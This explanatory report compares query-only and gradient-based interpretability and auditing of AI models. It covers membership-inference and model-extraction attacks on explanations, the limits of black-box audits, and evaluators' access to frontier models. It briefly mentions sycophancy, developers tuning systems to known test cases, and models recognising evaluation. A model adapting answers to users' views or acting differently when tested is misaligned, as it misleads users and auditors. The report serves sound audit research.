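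Another reply was that a new architecture might be dangerous, but that this should not change anyone's priorities, because researchers will have to deal with AI systems in the order they appear and should therefore start with the current ones. This argument depends on how much warning researchers would have of a new architecture, which is a matter of forecasting.

Someone also objected that saliency maps have a poor record. Rumbelow answered that the best-known failures, maps that resembled the output of an edge detector, affected only some gradient-based methods, and that perturbation methods don't have this kind of problem. Adebayo and colleagues' tests support the first claim, since Guided Backpropagation failed them but the plain gradient passed. Results on BlockMNIST, where the right answer was known, contradict the second, because occlusion highlighted the uninformative half of the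 image just as gradient methods did.

The claim that black-box methods were neglected was never true of machine learning as a whole, since LIME and KernelSHAP were already popular. It was more plausible for researchers concerned with dangerous AI, many of whom studied networks' internals. Even in their field, querying the model has become a standard baseline. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, an essay that defends research on internals, complains that this research now has to compete with black-box baselines that don't have its overhead.

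### Models that offer no gradient

Ordinary customers of a closed model have a simple reason to rely on queries, since they have no access to gradients. But the company chooses to withhold that access, and nothing about the model requires it to. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) describes interfaces that would let an outsider run calculations on a model's internals while the weights stay on the company's servers.

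Some systems have no useful gradient, even for people with full access to them. The output of a decision tree, for instance, changes only in jumps. Suppose a lender's model averages the votes of 100 trees, and seven of them split applicants at some income between £30,000 and £35,000. Querying the model can show the effect of raising an applicant's income from £30,000 to £35,000, but the gradient at £30,000 is almost certainly zero.

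The lender still isn't limited to querying the model. A decision tree is a list of explicit rules, and some versions of Shapley values use this structure directly. A model without a useful gradient can therefore be easier to understand from inside than a neural network.

The case for queries is stronger for systems made of several parts. A customer-service system, for example, might search a company's documents, pick the best match and pass it to a language model, which writes the answer. As the wording of a question changes, the choice of document stays the same until another document ranks higher. Gradients can show how the language model responds to the chosen document, but they can't pass through the choice itself. An investigator can remove the document from the collection, ask the question again and see whether the answer changes. This also tests the whole system, including any part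 the investigator doesn't know about.

### Explanations that reveal private data

A company might withhold gradients to protect the privacy of the people in its training data. *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, by Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019), tests the risk to them with membership inference, an attack that tries to determine whether a particular record was in the training data. If a model was trained on a cancer clinic's records, a successful attack reveals that someone was a patient there.

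Gradients can help because training makes a model confident about the examples it has seen. In a two-class model that gives an answer the probability $p = 1/(1 + e^{-w \cdot x})$, the gradient of that probability is

$$\nabla p = p(1 - p)\,w$$

The gradient is $0.0099w$ at $p = 0.99$ and $0.24w$ at $p = 0.6$, about 24 times as long. A short gradient therefore suggests a training example. Shokri and colleagues measured the variance of the gradient's entries and guessed "member" whenever it was below a threshold. Half of the records they tested were members, so random guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

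| Data | Features | Accuracy on training data | Accuracy on new data | Attack better than guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase (shopping histories) | 600 | 100% | 75% | Yes |
| Texas (hospital stays) | 6,170 | 98% | 52% | Yes |
| CIFAR-100 | 3,072 | 97% | 29% | No |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 93% | 53% | No |
| Hospital (diabetic patients) | 127 | 64% | 61% | No |
| Adult (census records) | 24 | 85% | 85% | No |

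The attack worked only on models that did much better on their training data than on new data, and it became more accurate with longer training, which increased this overfitting. But it failed on the CIFAR-100 model, which overfit the most, because the variance of the gradient differed greatly from image to image. In further tests on artificial data, gradient size had almost no correlation with membership in the training set when the data had fewer than about 100 features.

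Where the attack worked, the gradient added little to the information in the model's probabilities. Attacks based on the probabilities also succeeded on Purchase and Texas, and combining several sources of information did no better than using the best one alone. Similarly, in the two-class formula, $p$ determines the length of the gradient once $w$ is fixed. Releasing gradients therefore adds the most risk when a service would otherwise return only a label.

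Attacks that used LIME or SmoothGrad did no better than chance, but this is weak evidence that query-only explanations are safe. SmoothGrad uses gradients, so it is not a query-only method. LIME is slow, so Shokri and colleagues tested it only in a smaller experiment on Purchase and Texas, with 1,000 training records per model. Attacks using the plain gradient also failed on Purchase in that experiment, so LIME looked safer only on Texas. Shokri and colleagues suspect that LIME and SmoothGrad reveal little about membership because they evaluate the model on unrealistic inputs, far from anything it has memorised. They point out that this may be a flaw, because a good explanation should reflect when a model answers correctly only because it has memorised a record.

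Later attacks have used query-only explanations. In *SoK*, Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026) review 25 studies and conclude that no family of explanations is uniformly unsafe. In one of these studies, the attackers used seven methods, including LIME and SHAP, to choose which parts of an image to alter, then measured how the model's confidence changed. On CIFAR-100, they identified between 2.2 and 3.7 per cent of the training images while wrongly flagging only 0.1 per cent of the other images as training images. However, a version of the attack that used no explanation also did much better than older attacks, so the explanations account for only part of the improvement.

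Shapley values can also reveal the input. In a linear model, the marginal score of a feature is its weight times the difference between its value and its average. If the weight for age is 2, the average age is 40 and age has a score of 20 in someone's report, that person is 50. Anyone who obtains the report and knows the model can work this out.

Gradients do have a clear disadvantage for a company that wants to keep its model secret. A single gradient reveals all the weights of a linear model. Oksuz and colleagues describe an experiment on handwritten digits in which a copy of a small network reached 95 per cent accuracy after 10 gradient queries, but needed 1,000 queries when they returned only labels. Withholding explanations only partly protects a model, because attackers can compute their own from the model's answers.

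These are reasons to be careful about publishing explanations, but they don't apply in the same way to an auditor who examines gradients on the company's own computers and publishes only conclusions.

### Choosing a realistic change

A better reason to use queries is that the investigator can choose which change to the input to test. A gradient gives the rate at which the output changes in any direction, including a realistic one, but only for infinitesimal steps. It can't show what happens when a different dog replaces the one in a photograph, or when a sentence is removed from a prompt. A query can test either change directly. If the original and changed inputs are both realistic, the comparison also doesn't depend on how the model behaves on inputs unlike its training data.

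This freedom doesn't ensure a good choice. KernelSHAP uses only queries, but many of the inputs it creates combine values that never occur together. Even when every input is realistic, the result can be hard to interpret. Suppose a model scores job applications, and replacing the name "Oliver" with "Fatima" lowers a score from 0.8 to 0.6. Both applications are realistic, but the new name changes the applicant's apparent sex and ethnicity. The investigator has to test other names to separate the two effects.

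| Name | Score |
|---|---|
| Oliver | 0.8 |
| Emily | 0.8 |
| Ahmed | 0.6 |
| Fatima | 0.6 |

In this invented example, the scores differ by apparent ethnicity but not by apparent sex. A real test would need many names of each kind, because a single name may also suggest an age or a social class. Someone would also have to suspect in advance that names matter.

When two features always occur together, only an unrealistic query can separate their effects on the prediction. An investigator who chooses the queries can send one, which is an advantage over a method with a fixed set of changes. But an engineer who has the weights can send the same queries, so this advantage is not a reason to rely on queries alone.

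### Conditions that nobody thinks to try

A reader of Rumbelow's proposal objected with the example of a dolphin classifier that relies on the background colour when the animal is in water and on the animal's shape everywhere else. Let $b$ be 1 for a blue background and $s$ be 1 for a dolphin's shape. One model that behaves like this is

$$f(b, s) = b + s - bs$$

which gives 1 for "dolphin" and 0 for anything else.

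| Photograph | $b$ | $s$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphin at sea | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Boat at sea | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Dolphin on a beach | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Dog on a beach | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An investigator who tests only photographs taken at sea will find that the animal never affects the answer, and may conclude that the classifier just detects water. Testing a photograph of the dolphin on the beach would reveal the mistake, but only someone who thought of that possibility would include it.

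Gradients don't solve the problem. The derivatives are $1 - s$ with respect to the background and $1 - b$ with respect to the shape, so both are zero for the dolphin at sea. A gradient explanation describes the model near one input, and here it would reveal neither rule.

LIME could reveal both because its images are unrealistic. It would grey out the background in some samples, and the classifier would then recognise the dolphin by its shape. A more realistic method might miss this. If an image generator has learned that dolphins live in the sea, it will replace one stretch of sea with another, and the classifier will still label every altered image a dolphin. Realistic changes show how the classifier behaves in situations that the data contain, but the investigator may need to know how it behaves in rare ones.

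The objection favours methods that go beyond gradients and analyse the network's computation. If researchers found the part of the network that detects water, they could try to prove which inputs activate it, and the proof would cover photographs that nobody had thought of. Casper and colleagues agree that understanding the mechanism can provide evidence that a failure doesn't exist, whereas queries can only reveal a failure by finding an input that causes it. But they call scaling up such thorough analysis an open challenge.

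The limits of querying become more severe as the number of possible conditions grows. Twenty yes-or-no conditions have 1,048,576 combinations. If a model misbehaves under exactly one combination, 10,000 random queries have about a 1 per cent chance of finding it. But an investigator who knew that the output was linear in the 20 conditions would need only 21 well-chosen queries to determine the output for every combination.

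This supports a further reply to Rumbelow, that it's hard to say anything useful about models in general. Every computer program fits the same very general description, so few strong conclusions follow from it. An investigator using a query-only method can reliably describe how any system responded to the inputs tried, for example that covering a patch lowered the score by 0.3. Predicting the output for other inputs requires assumptions about the system, and these may fail when the architecture changes.

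### Why auditors ask for more than queries

Casper and colleagues extend the argument from single explanations to audits, in which outsiders assess whether an AI system is safe or fair. They give several reasons why queries are not enough:

- Auditors have to guess which inputs matter, and the results depend on their guesses. A system can pass simple tests for discrimination and still reach its decisions through biased reasoning.
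- Auditors can't study the parts of a system separately. If a chatbot refuses a request, for example, they can't tell whether the language model refused or a separate filter blocked its answer.
- Explanations computed from queries often fail to identify which features caused a decision, and a dishonest developer can make them misleading.

Gradients do little to remove these problems. A developer can manipulate them too, as in Anders and colleagues' loan example, and they often did badly in Basu and Chakraborty's tests of language models. Casper and colleagues mention gradient explanations as another tool for auditors, but they argue more convincingly for other uses of internal access, such as testing a filter separately or retraining a model to see whether it has hidden abilities.

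Casper and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, a language model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Suppose an auditor worries that a chatbot adapts its answers to the user's politics. Queries can show that it does, but if they don't, that is only weak evidence that it doesn't. Casper and colleagues suggest testing whether a classifier can determine the user's politics from the model's internal activity. If it can't, the model is much less likely to be adapting its answers.

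This test may rarely give such reassurance. If the user has written "I'm a conservative" and the model can repeat the statement later, the information must be available inside the model. The auditor would then have to find out whether the model uses that information when it answers. One way is to change the statement and compare the answers, which requires only queries.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues for using queries in audits. It describes black-box access as "minimally necessary" because it provides concrete evidence about the system people use, whatever its internal design. It also says the results are guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice. This holds for the inputs tested but may not hold for similar inputs outside the test. Casper and colleagues warn that a developer who knows the test cases can adjust the system's answers to them. Apollo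 Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) also lists evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it, among the limits of testing a finished model.

The two positions are compatible. Queries are necessary because an analysis of the internals has to match what the system does. Whether they are sufficient depends on the claim. One more query may be enough to tell an applicant whether a different income would have changed a loan decision, but an auditor needs much more to certify that no applicant's name affects any decision.

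### What explanation rules require

In January 2024, Casper and colleagues reviewed rules on explaining automated decisions. The rules mostly leave open how to produce the explanation, and none that the review describes specifically requires gradients or other internal information. In the European Union, people harmed by an automated decision may have a right to an explanation, and large online platforms must be transparent about systems such as ranking algorithms.

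Guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, comes closest to requiring more than querying the model. Its principle of explanation accuracy is that an explanation "correctly reflects the reason for generating the output" or the system's process, or both. An explanation of a closed model computed from a different model, as in RoPE-LIME, could easily fail this standard. Querying the model itself might meet the standard for a narrow claim, such as that a higher income would have led to approval. A claim about the system's process is harder to support from outside, because systems with different internals can give the same answers.

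The EU also has a code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI, which covers outside evaluation of risks, not explanations of individual decisions. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that the code calls for "appropriate" access to the model without defining the term. They propose three levels of access. At the lowest, evaluators can only query the model. The middle level adds limited internal information such as log-probabilities, and only the highest includes full access to gradients. On their reading, the code would accept each level in some circumstances, so it doesn't generally require more than queries.

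### The access that evaluators have

In 2025, outside evaluators mostly tested models through queries, sometimes on versions that the public couldn't use. OpenAI reported in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) that outside testers had received early versions of its o3 model and the final release candidates. Charnock and colleagues found that evaluators often had little time, with only about a week for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Under the code of practice, at least 20 working days is appropriate for most evaluations. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) described access to models' internals as "highly limited" and dependent on the developer's discretion.

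Access widened in 2026, at first mainly through more information about the models. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR, an independent evaluator, test their most capable internal models. METR could read the models' raw chains of thought, the text in which they reason before answering, and received confidential information about how the companies used and monitored the models. Both helped METR assess risks, but neither provides gradients or activations. The companies could also withdraw without an announcement.

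In September, the heads of leading AI companies committed to hosting outside evaluators with access similar to that of employees, as GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* describes. More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), under which evaluators should disclose their methods and what kind of access they have. Readers of explanations also need this disclosure to know whether a claim about a model's reasoning is based on the model's answers or its internals.

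Anthropic gave METR employee-level access to its internal systems in October, as Abdullahi (2026) reported in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*. OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on November 16. Depending on the evaluation, these agreements can include access to unreleased versions of models, source code and training data. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

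One of the four, the interpretability company Goodfire, is to analyse the internals of OpenAI's models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it also plans to publish findings. Another, Apollo Research, will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential evidence from them, but not to remove conclusions just because they are unfavourable. Readers may therefore learn what an evaluator concluded from a model's internals without being able to check it, whereas anyone with access to the same version of a public model can repeat a published set of queries.
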